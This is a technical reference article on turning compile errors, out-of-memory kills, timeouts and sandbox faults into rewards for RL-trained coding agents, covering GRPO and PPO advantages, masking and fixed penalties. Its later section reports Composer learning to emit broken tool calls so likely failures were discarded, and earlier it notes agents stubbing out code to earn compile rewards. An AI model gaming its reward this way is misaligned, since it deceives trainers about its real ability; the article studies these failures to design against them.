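# Turning compile errors, out-of-memory failures and other unscored outcomes into rewards for coding agents

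## How a coding agent is trained by running its code

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. Many developers now train such agents by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a model attempts a task, receives a number, called a reward, that rates the attempt, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned higher rewards. Programming suits these methods because a computer can check much of the work by compiling a program, running it and comparing the output with the right answer. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that most rewards in the field come from this kind of execution.

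Many runs, however, never produce an output to compare. The compiler rejects the program, the program crashes, or the machine stops it for taking too long or using too much memory. These runs return only a message, but the training algorithm still needs a numerical reward, so someone has to choose one.

### One training step

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon runs for this sort of training. Each task has a written issue, a code repository at a fixed commit, a disk image with the software the repository needs, and a set of tests. The system uses the image to start a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own memory and time limits. The standard sandbox here has two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory.

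The agent then works inside the sandbox over many turns. In each turn, the model writes a command or an edit, and the sandbox executes it and returns the output, which the model reads before its next turn. One complete attempt, including all the agent's actions and the environment's responses, is a rollout. When the agent stops, the training program extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. The result becomes the reward, the single number that the training algorithm receives for the rollout. The reward is zero if the tests fail or the patch does not apply. If the training program recognises an infrastructure fault, it retries the grading, and if the retries produce no result, it draws a new rollout. It then releases both sandboxes and passes the reward to the learner, the program that adjusts the model's parameters.

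Yan and colleagues count 3.1 million sandboxes across 122 training runs in two weeks, with up to 11,858 in use at once. Nobody can read failures one by one at that volume, so the scoring rule has to handle all of them. Sandbox faults can also be common. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another coding agent, making its sandbox more reliable cut the feedback error rate from roughly 16% to below 2%.

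Other systems arrange the loop more simply. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the agent has only a command shell, and the task's checks run in the same sandbox when the rollout ends. For contest-style programming exercises, there may be no conversation. The model writes one program, and the executor compiles it and runs it on a list of test inputs.

The limits on a sandbox matter here because they create some of the failures. The one in *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) caps processor time, virtual memory, stack space and the size of any file, and permits only listed system calls. Someone sets each cap, often with an eye to cost. On one type of machine in Amazon's cluster, 46 standard sandboxes would fit by processor count but only 21 fit by memory, so a more generous memory limit means fewer rollouts at once. For time, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement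 Learning for Code Generation* (2026) uses this rule:

$$t_{\text{timeout}} = \operatorname{clamp}(3 \cdot t_{\text{reference}},\ 10\text{ s},\ 30\text{ s})$$

Here $t_{\text{reference}}$ is the running time of a known correct solution, and the clamp keeps the limit between 10 and 30 seconds. If the known solution takes one second, the agent's program can take up to ten times as long, but if it takes 20 seconds, the agent's program can take only 1.5 times as long. The relative slowdown that causes a timeout therefore varies from task to task.

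### From reward to update

The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $a$ is the action, $s$ is the situation in which the model acts and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. In *ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the situation includes the task description and every earlier action and response. The agent can therefore read an error message and try a repair within the same rollout, and the trainer can also use the failure when it sets the reward. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which only the tokens (word fragments) that the model generated enter the update, so the model is not trained to write the error messages.

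A reward on its own does not tell the learner which way to move. A score of 0.6 is good on a task where the model usually gets 0.3 and poor where it usually gets 0.9. The learner therefore works with the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a rollout scored than a baseline. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the common form of the update direction:

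$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make action $a_t$ more probable. It is multiplied by the advantage $\hat A_t$, so a positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage of either sign has a stronger effect. The formula averages these products over a batch of $N$ sampled actions.

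Schulman and colleagues' own method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adds a restraint on how far one batch can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once an action with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO with this setting reached an average normalised score of 0.82. The same objective without clipping or any other penalty scored −0.39, where zero was the score of a random policy.

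For its baseline PPO usually relies on a second model, the value model, which learns to predict the reward still to come from a given point in the rollout. That model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples several rollouts of the same task, called a group, and lets them serve as one another's baseline. If the $G$ rollouts in a group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group mean $\mu$, divided by the group standard deviation $\sigma$:

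$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The original work sampled 64 answers per question. Li and colleagues use groups of eight. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) samples 32 programs for each of eight prompts, or 256 per batch.

GRPO can make the same behaviour more or less likely, depending on the other rollouts in the group. Li and colleagues train an agent to repair code that does not compile. They give 0 to a patch that still fails to compile, 0.5 to one that compiles but does not make the right repair, and 1 to one that does both. Suppose four rollouts earn 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the advantages are roughly +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, and GRPO makes the behaviour that earned 0.5 more likely. If the four rollouts instead earn 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, the advantage for 0.5 is about −1.73, and GRPO makes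 that behaviour less likely.

The value chosen for a failure therefore enters the group mean and changes the advantage of every other rollout in the group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all the samples solve a problem or none does, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Mishra and colleagues try to keep such groups out of one of their training sets by including only tasks that an earlier version of the model solved on the first round in one to three of four trials.

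GRPO in its basic form also gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in a rollout. An agent may spend twenty turns finding a bug and then misspell a variable in the last edit. If the misspelling leaves the rollout below the group mean, training makes all twenty turns less likely, along with the misspelling. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) contrasts GRPO with PPO, whose value model can in principle tell the turns apart because it estimates the expected reward at each point. But *DeepSeekMath* notes that a value model that is accurate at every token is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. Both methods are still used for code. Liu and colleagues chose PPO, and KAT-Coder-V2.5 uses a version of it with a learned value estimate.

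### What the executor returns

The reward starts from whatever the executor, the software that runs the code, sends back. The main possibilities are these:

| Outcome | What comes back | Does it carry a number to use as a reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler diagnostics | Error messages, usually with a file and line | No |
| Exception | The type of error and where it arose | No |
| Failed tests | A list of passes and failures, sometimes with expected and actual output | In part: a count of passed tests |
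| Timeout | Notice that the time limit ran out | No |
| Process killed for memory | A memory error, or only a signal that the process died | No |
| Missing or malformed output | Nothing that the grader can read as an answer | No |
| Invalid tool call | A rejection from the tool | No |
| Measured score | Accuracy, loss, running time or speedup | Yes |

Error messages often contain numbers that describe the fault but don't score the attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) includes sample feedback from a coding environment. One sample is a memory error that lists lines 91 and 25 of the program and gives the start of the last input. Another shows an answer of 6 where the test expected 22.875. Both would help a programmer, but neither the line numbers nor the gap between the answers measures how close the program is to correct, since a one-character mistake can throw the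 answer off by any amount.

Even a count of passed tests needs a rule to turn it into a reward. For an exercise on cleaning up phone numbers, Mishra and colleagues run twelve checks, add a point for each pass, subtract one for each failure and divide by twelve. A program that passes ten checks earns +2/3 on a scale from −1 to +1. In the Amazon system, a patch that fails any test earns zero.

Each label also records only one failure, even if the program has several. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) describes the standard judging procedure from programming contests. The judge first tries to compile the program and reports a compile error if that fails. Otherwise it runs each test and distinguishes runtime errors, exceeded time limits, exceeded memory limits and wrong answers. The verdict is the first failure it finds, so the label can depend on the order of the tests.

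The recorded outcome can also depend on the limits. A program that would have exhausted its memory is recorded as a timeout if it reaches the time limit first. When *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated a run with 100 times the original time budget, between 5% and 14% of the programs that had timed out, depending on the setting, ended with an out-of-memory error. A trainer who penalises timeouts lightly, on the assumption that the programs are correct but slow, is also lenient with some that would have crashed.

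### What a coherent reward requires

Liu and colleagues train an agent to do machine-learning engineering. It edits code that trains a model, runs the code and tries to improve the result. A successful run yields a metric such as validation accuracy or loss, and they observe that such metrics serve naturally as rewards. Compile errors and out-of-memory failures yield no such metric, so the designer must fit them in while keeping the reward as a whole "coherent". Liu and colleagues use a formula that assigns fixed values to failures and a scaled improvement to successful edits.

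Leaving a failed rollout's reward at zero is still a choice about how it ranks against the others. Zero ranks it last when the other rollouts are scored by accuracy and get between 0.6 and 0.8. But if they are scored by change in accuracy, zero ranks a crash above any program that ran but lowered accuracy.

Liu and colleagues do not define "coherent". Four working criteria, this reference's own, make the word specific enough to test a scoring scheme against:

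1. A better outcome never scores lower than a worse one. Li and colleagues' scale meets this for code repair, since a patch that compiles but makes the wrong repair earns more than one that fails to compile and less than a correct one.

2. The gaps between scores reflect how much worse one outcome is than another. If a missing bracket costs a full point while a rise in accuracy from 70% to 90% earns 0.2, the reward treats the bracket as five times as important as the improvement.

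3. The agent is charged only for what it caused. Yan and colleagues found that 15 of 500 reference patches, the accepted solutions to their tasks, received different verdicts under different execution conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outbound network traffic, so an agent could submit the accepted solution and still score zero.

4. Avoiding a penalty is never easier than doing the task. An agent rewarded only for compiling can comment out the faulty line or put an empty stub in its place, shortcuts that Li and colleagues describe, and either may take less work than a repair.

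These criteria can conflict. Li and colleagues award 0.5 for compiling partly because correct repairs are rare early in training, and without a middle value most groups would contain little to rank. But the stub also receives 0.5. In the weaker of the two example groups above, the patch that only compiled had an advantage of +0.30, so the update would have made its method more likely whether it was a genuine repair that nearly worked or just deleted a line. Withholding the 0.5 would stop rewarding the stub, but it would also score the nearly correct repair no higher than code that does not compile.

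## Telling failures the agent caused from failures of the system

To penalize the agent only for failures it caused, a trainer has to find the cause of each one, and the message that ends a run is often not enough to identify it. An out-of-memory (OOM) failure may mean that the agent chose too large a batch size, the number of examples its program processes at once. It may also mean that the memory limit was too low for any sensible solution, or that another job on the same machine had already taken the memory. A timeout may come from an infinite loop in the agent's code, or from a harmless program having to wait for a processor or disk.

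An invalid tool call can be caused by the software around the agent rather than by the agent itself. In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) train agents through harnesses, the programs that pass a model's output to its tools and return the results. Many harnesses parse the output while the model is still writing, and in rare cases the parser cuts off a correct tool call. Song, Bai and colleagues therefore wait until the turn is complete and parse the output once.

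If the trainer scores a server crash as the agent's failure, the agent becomes less likely to repeat sound behaviour. But if the trainer excuses a crash the agent caused, training doesn't discourage the behaviour that led to it.

### Evidence about the cause

The easiest evidence to collect is the exit status, a number that a process returns when it ends. On Linux, a status of 137 usually means that the process received a kill signal it could not ignore. The operating system sends that signal when memory runs out, but a supervisor that enforces a time limit may send it too, so the status alone can't distinguish a memory failure from a timeout. A Python memory exception is more informative because it gives the line that requested the memory, though that line may not be the cause if something else had already filled the memory.

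Sandboxes usually run in containers, which are isolated compartments that share one machine. When memory runs out, the Linux system log shows whether a container reached its own limit or the whole machine ran short. If a container holding a single rollout reached its own limit, the agent's processes filled it, and the remaining question is whether the limit was reasonable. If the machine ran short, the operating system chooses a process to kill largely by how much memory it is using. That process may not be the one whose request exhausted the machine's memory, so a trainer needs a record of which process was allocating memory as well as which one died.

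Comparing elapsed time with processor time helps explain a timeout. In a 60-second run, a program that used 58 seconds of processor time was computing, possibly in a loop, while one that used two seconds was waiting. The agent's code can also cause the waiting, for example if it expects keyboard input that never comes or has two threads that each wait for the other. The queue's log can show whether the machine caused the delay.

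Many systems reduce this evidence to a labeled reason for stopping. The compile tool that Li and colleagues give their code-repair agent sorts failed builds into code errors, timeouts, memory failures, system limits and environment errors. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to fix issues in real repositories and record whether it submitted its work, ran out of time, turns or tokens, or lost its container or server. These labels let a program sort thousands of failures without a human reader. But "timeout" and "out of memory" describe symptoms, so somebody still has to write the rule that assigns the blame.

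A rerun can test the explanation for a failure. The trainer runs the same tests on the same patch and changes only the limit. If the patch now passes, the limit decided the first result. If the patch runs out of memory again with four times as much available, the program's own memory use is the more likely cause. The trainer can also rerun the patch at the old limit on a lightly loaded machine, and if it passes there, the fault was temporary. Reruns don't establish what limit is fair. A solution that needs 12 GiB where the accepted one needs 1 GiB will pass on a large enough machine, but the trainer may still want to discourage it. Reruns are also much easier at the grading stage, where the trainer only has to apply a patch, than in the middle of a rollout, where a hundred earlier commands may have changed the sandbox.

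### How often the system is at fault

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes an audit of rollouts sampled early in the reinforcement learning of the model's predecessor, KAT-Coder-V2. Roughly 16% of them contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Training had crashed or improved only slowly, and the developers at first blamed the learning algorithm. They put considerable effort into tuning its settings and trying new variants before they traced a significant part of the trouble to the environment.

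A shortage of disk space caused some of the timeouts in one training run. Each task has its own disk image, and the run pulled so many large images at once that disks reached about 95% of capacity at peak times. The machines then deleted old files almost continuously, sandboxes started slowly, and timeouts made 6–7% of all rollouts invalid. A rule that treats every timeout as an infinite loop would have penalized the agent for the disk shortage. After the developers began removing images that later steps were unlikely to need, steady disk use fell to about 60% and the share of rollouts lost to timeouts fell below 1%.

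The other large cause was environment variables set at the start of a remote sandbox, which could override the system's configuration. Some graders therefore read the wrong settings and returned wrong verdicts. This corrupted the result on another 6–7% of samples until a fix brought the rate below 1%. The fault left no error message, and no exit status or stop reason would reveal it, because the run ends normally with a plausible reward. A trainer can find such faults by grading solutions already known to be correct, as Yan and colleagues did with their reference patches.

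A single fault can also spoil many turns. In the worst cases in the KAT-Coder audit, a misaligned boundary in the sandbox's output left about 40 subsequent steps with empty observations. The agent could not see the results of its actions, so its behavior in those steps was poor evidence of its ability. The developers report that training collapses became about ten times rarer after they fixed most of these problems. This is a before-and-after comparison on one company's own system, so neither the 16% nor the improvement is a guide to the rate elsewhere.

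The same fault rates would affect more rollouts in GRPO than in KAT-Coder's PPO, because the rollouts in a GRPO group share a baseline. If faults struck rollouts independently at a rate of 16%, about 75% of groups of eight would contain at least one. At a rate of 2%, about 15% would. Real faults tend to cluster, since a full disk affects every sandbox on the machine, so fewer groups would be affected, but each would contain more wrong rewards.

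### How the memory limit changes the result

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how resource limits affect evaluation results. Anthropic changed only the resource limits while running one of its Claude models with the same harness on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work through a command-line terminal. The experiment involved no training, so the model's parameters stayed fixed.

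Anthropic began the experiment after finding that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing on container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Container software has separate settings for the memory it guarantees to a container and the limit at which it kills the container. The discrepancy arose because Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, which left no room for a brief spike in memory use, while the leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed their limit temporarily.

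Anthropic then compared six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no cap. The rate of infrastructure errors was 5.8% under strict enforcement, 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

Between strict enforcement and the threefold allowance, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the change in success was within the noise (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the limit while exploring and was not on the way to a solution. Beyond the threefold allowance, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points because the agent could use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries or running heavy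 test suites.

A crash can result from both the agent's choice and the system's memory limit, which makes it hard to blame either one alone. In one task, which asks for a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing the standard Python data-science libraries. This works when the container has plenty of memory, but when it has little, the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models default to writing the mathematics with only the standard library, which uses less memory.

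How much the memory limit matters depends on the tasks. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repository repairs, with ten attempts at each. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Two consequences for training seem likely, although the experiment did not test them. A trainer who excuses every memory kill under a strict limit would mostly be excusing attempts that were going to fail, which makes the policy look better than it is. The limit is also part of the task, because tight memory would favour programs that use little of it, while generous memory would also reward programs that use a lot. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit separately, with enough room between them to absorb spikes but not enough to raise scores beyond the noise. For Terminal-Bench, it judged a ceiling of three times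 the recommended resources reasonable. A trainer could calibrate a sandbox the same way before deciding how much to penalise a memory kill.

### Score, retry, mask or route

The simplest approach is to score every run without a result as a failure. This requires no evidence about causes, and the agent can't avoid a bad score by crashing. It works tolerably when system faults are rare, but at the fault rates in the KAT-Coder audit, it would penalize the agent at random in a large share of tasks.

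Some designers give resource failures a neutral reward instead. Liu and colleagues, for example, assign zero for resource exhaustion. In GRPO, however, a zero is not neutral, because the resulting advantage depends on the other rewards in the group.

When a fault is temporary, retrying avoids having to choose a reward for the failure. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source service for running sandboxes. The service's client software retries, with growing delays, when a connection drops or the service is briefly unavailable. When a command exceeds its time limit, the service kills it and every process it started, so that no leftover process uses memory during later turns.

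When a run is killed for running out of memory, the trainer could also retry it with a higher limit. That would save a good solution whose memory use spiked only briefly. But if every killed run is retried this way, the higher limit becomes the real one, and the agent loses any reason to stay under the lower one.

When the system clearly failed, the usual response is to mask the rollout, which means leaving it out of the training update. Song, Huang and colleagues mask rollouts whose container failed or whose server returned an error. Song, Bai and colleagues discard rollouts that hit an explicit sandbox failure, such as a failed start or an HTTP error, and exclude them from both the advantage calculation and the update.

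Masking also changes which rollouts the model trains on, because long rollouts have more chances to hit a fault. If each turn carried a 0.2% risk of a fault, 96% of 20-turn rollouts would finish without one but only 82% of 100-turn rollouts would, so even a perfectly fair masking rule would tilt the training data towards short rollouts. Retrying the failed operation avoids this bias. The Amazon system's last resort, drawing a new rollout, doesn't avoid it, since the replacement is also more likely to finish if it is short.

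Song, Huang and colleagues give partial credit when an agent reaches a time, turn or token limit with a correct patch it has not submitted. Early in their training, about 20% of rollouts ran out of budget without submitting a patch and received no reward. The agent often kept writing and revising tests when it could have submitted. When the team graded the unsubmitted patches afterwards, about 24.3% resolved the issue, or nearly 5% of all rollouts. The system now submits whatever patch exists when the budget ends and gives it half the normal reward (0.5) if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

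This recovers real successes, but it counts every timeout as the agent's failure. On machines like the ones in the KAT-Coder audit, a correct rollout slowed by a full disk would lose half its reward. The mask may make the opposite mistake with crashes, excusing some that the agent caused. It covers container failures, including crashes of the environment, and an agent whose program exhausts the container's memory might cause such a crash.

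Li and colleagues go furthest in routing failures by cause. Their agent works on C and C++ repositories with a median of about 308,000 lines, so compilation is slow and takes a lot of memory. They first try to prevent faults by running model inference, ordinary sandbox commands and compilation in separate queues, with a tight limit on how many compilations run at once. Rollouts that still end abnormally take one of three routes:

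- **Full masking** applies where the team sees no causal link to the agent's decisions. It covers sandboxes that fail to start, interrupted inference, and final compilations that time out or that the system kills for memory. It also covers rollouts that overflow the model's context (the text it can take in at once), reach the output limit for a single turn, or have two compilation timeouts in a row.
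- **A last-step penalty** applies where the agent's output breaks down at the end. The triggers are more than five tool calls in one turn, or a phrase of 15 to 50 tokens repeated more than 30 times. The system gives the rollout a reward of 0 but trains only on its final turn, so the earlier work escapes punishment.
- **Normal scoring** applies to everything else, including rollouts that use up all 50 turns.

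Some failures in the full-masking group may be the agent's fault. C++ code can make a compiler run out of memory, for instance through deeply recursive templates, and the agent writes the text that overflows its context. Song, Huang and colleagues treat token limits as the agent's responsibility, which seems the more natural reading.

Nobody has measured which parts of this routing matter. Li and colleagues kept it fixed in all their reported comparisons because removing any single component in preliminary runs often led to early collapse or unstable training. They give no figures for those runs. This suggests that some such control was necessary on their cluster, but it cannot show that each boundary is in the right place.

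### A quarantine rule for shared servers

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, distinguish agent failures from system failures differently. They train an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark in which it writes Python code to operate simulated everyday applications. Hidden tests check the final state of those applications, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Worker processes on shared servers execute the code, and rollouts can share a worker, so one rollout's memory use can make another fail.

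Their rule asks what produced the failure, whatever form the failure took. These cases score 0, exactly as a wrong answer does:

- a timeout that the agent caused with an infinite loop or an unreasonable pattern of requests
- a rollout whose own allocation exhausted its memory budget
- a series of requests that corrupted only that rollout's state.

The system drops a rollout, or quarantines it, only when the server attributes the fault to itself:

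- the operating system killed the worker for memory while another rollout was the one allocating it
- a worker process crashed or stopped responding
- corrupted state spread from one rollout to another
- a request failed at the level of the infrastructure.

An out-of-memory kill can be the agent's failure or the system's, depending on which rollout allocated the memory. But Li and colleagues' rule masks any final compilation that the system killed for memory.

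The quarantine was part of a larger repair of the servers. Pu and colleagues also capped each worker's memory, replaced unhealthy workers automatically, set timeouts on requests and isolated each rollout's state. Before this work, otherwise similar runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks completed. Afterwards, comparable training recipes reached 73–74% under the same evaluation. That gain of 26 or 27 points exceeds the effect of any single change they tested in the training method. For example, cutting the group size from 32 rollouts to 8 lowered performance by 16.4 points.

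It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the quarantine. Pu and colleagues could not separate the benefit of fewer false failures from that of losing fewer rollouts in the first place. They did not record how many rollouts the rule excluded at each step, and they did not make the obvious comparison by retraining with every quarantined rollout scored as a failure. A server that stopped corrupting its state might account for most of the improvement even without a quarantine.

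Pu and colleagues also call the attribution a heuristic. If the server classifies a crash the agent caused as a server fault, the rule removes a real failure and makes the group look better than it was. The opposite error leaves a false failure in the group. They know of no way to make the attribution exact when the agent runs arbitrary code inside the environment's own processes.

The harm from a wrong attribution also depends on the penalty. In a second experiment, on repository repair, crashes, timeouts and missing patches receive a reward of −0.2, while a patch that fails its tests receives 0. Under that scale, an agent wrongly blamed for a server crash would receive a lower reward than one that submitted a wrong patch.

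### Dropping a rollout before or after normalisation

Pu and colleagues remove quarantined rollouts before they calculate the group's mean and standard deviation. The order matters because, in GRPO, a false zero changes the advantage of every other rollout. With rewards of 0 and 1, and $k$ passes in a group of $n$, the advantages of a pass and of a failure simplify to

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}}$$

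A group of eight might contain two passes, four real failures and two server crashes. If the crashes count as zeros, then $n = 8$ and $k = 2$, and a pass has an advantage of $\sqrt{6/2} = 1.73$. If the system removes them first, then $n = 6$, and a pass has an advantage of $\sqrt{4/2} = 1.41$. Li and colleagues use an intermediate approach to keep the group size fixed, including the crashes in the group's statistics but excluding them from the update.

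| Treatment of the two crashes | Each pass | Each real failure | Each crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 and train on them | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Count as 0 in the statistics, then mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | No update |
| Remove before the statistics | +1.41 | −0.71 | No update |

Scoring system crashes as zero makes the task look harder than it was, which gives passes too much credit and real failures too small a penalty. Masking the crashes afterwards does not undo this.

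The effect is clear in a group with two passes and six server crashes. Removing the crashes leaves two equal rewards, so both advantages are zero. If the crashes count as zero rewards instead, each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 only because its server worked.

The intermediate arrangement also changes what the advantages add up to. When the system removes the crashes first, the advantages of the six remaining rollouts add up to zero, because two passes at +1.41 balance four failures at −0.71. When the crashes stay in the statistics, those six advantages add up to about +1.15, so the update pushes slightly towards whatever the six rollouts had in common, including not crashing. If the server caused the crashes, this push is noise and may favour short rollouts. If the agent caused them, it mildly discourages crashing.

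Descriptions of masking often leave unclear whether it happens before or after the advantage calculation. Song, Bai and colleagues state that sandbox failures enter neither the advantage nor the update. Song, Huang and colleagues write that they exclude failed containers from the reward computation, yet their formula also assigns such rollouts a reward of 0. Their groups have only four rollouts, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the other three, so a single false zero would have a third of the weight in each of the other rollouts' baselines. Reproducing either system requires knowing which calculation the code performs.

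### When an agent learns to get its failures discarded

Throwing away doubtful rollouts may let the agent avoid being penalized for its failures, though it looks cautious. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a case from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on sessions with real users. It releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and can release the next version about five hours later.

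When training Composer, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to emit a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples. They report no rates from before or after the change, so their account shows that the behaviour can arise but not how common it was.

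A discarded example has no effect on the update, so nothing rewards the broken call directly. The call can still become more likely because the probabilities of all possible next actions add up to one. When an honest attempt at a hard task fails and gets a negative advantage, its probability falls, and the other actions gain what it loses. The broken call is one of those actions, and no update ever lowers its probability directly. Its probability therefore rises on tasks where honest attempts score below the baseline on average, which are the tasks the model tends to fail.

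GRPO only partly protects against this. If the system removes discarded rollouts before computing advantages, the remaining advantages sum to zero, so at the start of a rollout the agent has no net incentive to choose either an honest attempt or a broken call. This no longer holds later in the rollout. Suppose the agent is thirty turns in and its repair has gone badly wrong. Most ways of continuing end in failure, with an advantage of −0.71 each in the example above, while a broken call that voids the rollout brings no penalty. Training would then shift probability towards the broken call. This follows from the update formula, but none of the papers on the GRPO systems described here reports observing it.

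A mask is therefore safest for events that the agent cannot bring about. A container that fails before the agent's first action meets that standard easily. Several of the other exclusions do not:

- In Li and colleagues' system, an agent in trouble could write until it overflows its context or reaches the output limit, and the mask would spare it any penalty. In the last part of training with their full method, 84.2% of rollouts ended with the agent declaring itself finished and 1.4% at the turn limit. The remaining 14% or so ended in other ways, which include masked exits as well as penalised ones.
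- Song, Bai and colleagues discard a rollout when its record splits into too many branches, which usually means that the model has fallen into repeated or failed generation. One of their harnesses asks the model to try again after a malformed tool call, and each abandoned attempt adds a branch. A single malformed call does not help the agent escape, because the rollout continues and still gets its final reward. Enough of them could void the rollout.
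- Pu and colleagues' rule charges the agent for crashes it causes, so in principle it closes this route. The opening that remains is the server's judgement, since any crash that the server wrongly blames on itself is free.

In doubtful cases, such as when an agent overflows its context or sends a malformed call, the trainer can penalise only the final turn, following Li and colleagues' last-step penalty. Another option is the half reward that Song, Huang and colleagues use. Their system still grades the patch when an agent runs out of time, so the agent gains nothing by stalling. Cursor's fix works only if the calls it penalises really are broken. With the faulty parser that Song, Bai and colleagues found, it would have punished correct calls, so a trainer should check the parser before adding the penalty.

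Whatever the rule, a trainer can watch for this habit by counting masked rollouts by reason and by task. A growing share of masked rollouts on tasks that the policy usually fails would be a warning but not proof, since hard tasks also tend to run longer and use more memory, which exposes them to more genuine faults. It is fairer to compare hard and easy tasks whose rollouts are similar in length and memory use.

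## Fixed penalties for compile errors, runtime errors and failed tests

Once a trainer has decided that the agent caused a failure, the simplest way to score it is to assign a fixed reward to each type of failure. Several systems use the same four values, which date from 2022.

### From one compiler check to four values

In the earlier *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed the last 25 tokens of Python functions and trained a model, CodeGPT, to restore them. The reward was +1 if the completed function compiled and −1 if it did not. Their full method, CompCoder, also taught the model to predict which of its own completions would compile. CompCoder raised the share of completions that compiled from 46.84% to 94.48%.

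A reward for compiling ignores what the program does. Wang and colleagues point out that a blank string compiles, so a model can earn the reward without writing anything useful. They therefore penalised the model for drifting far from its starting point, set a minimum length for completions and counted whitespace-only output as bad. The completions stayed about as similar to the original code as before (64.53 against 64.47 on a 100-point scale), which suggests that the model was not just writing trivial code. But the researchers ran no tests, so the results don't show whether more of the completions worked.

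Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, did have tests. They trained CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems with about 21 tests each. Their reward depends on how far a program gets:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.0 |
| Compiles but hits a runtime error | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 |

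*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used the same four values with PPO in a system called PPOCoder. For tasks without tests, it went back to +1 for compiling and −1 for not compiling. The reward also included scores for structural similarity to a reference solution.

Graded penalties were attractive at the time because they distinguished between failed programs. Before reinforcement learning, Le and colleagues' model solved about 2% of the APPS test problems with one program per problem, so rewarding only complete success would have given nearly every program the same score.

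After training, the model passed more tests and produced fewer compile errors, but runtime errors became more common. Le and colleagues explain that programs that now compiled could still crash. Going from a compile error to a runtime error is an improvement on their scale, from −1 to −0.6. The training also included imitation of correct solutions, so the penalties may not account for all of the change.

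### Where the numbers came from

Le and colleagues write that the reward can be "defined heuristically" and give no reason for the particular values. Their ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, test other parts of the method.

Le and colleagues come close to testing the penalty values. They score each sampled program against a baseline, which is the program the model writes when it always picks the most probable next token. Before the baseline is subtracted, a program scores −1 if it fails to compile, −0.3 if it runs but fails a test, and +1 if it passes. A program that fails a test therefore receives −0.3 − (−1) = +0.7 if the baseline program fails to compile, and −0.3 − 1 = −1.3 if the baseline program passes. Without the baseline, every failed program has a negative score, even when it is better than what the model usually writes.

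The version without a baseline solved 1.36% of the problems, compared with 2.20% for the full method and 2.00% for the model before reinforcement learning. Training on the raw penalties therefore made the model worse. This is a good reason to score failures relative to a baseline, but every version used the same four reward values, so the results don't show whether the penalty for a runtime error should be 0.6 or 0.4.

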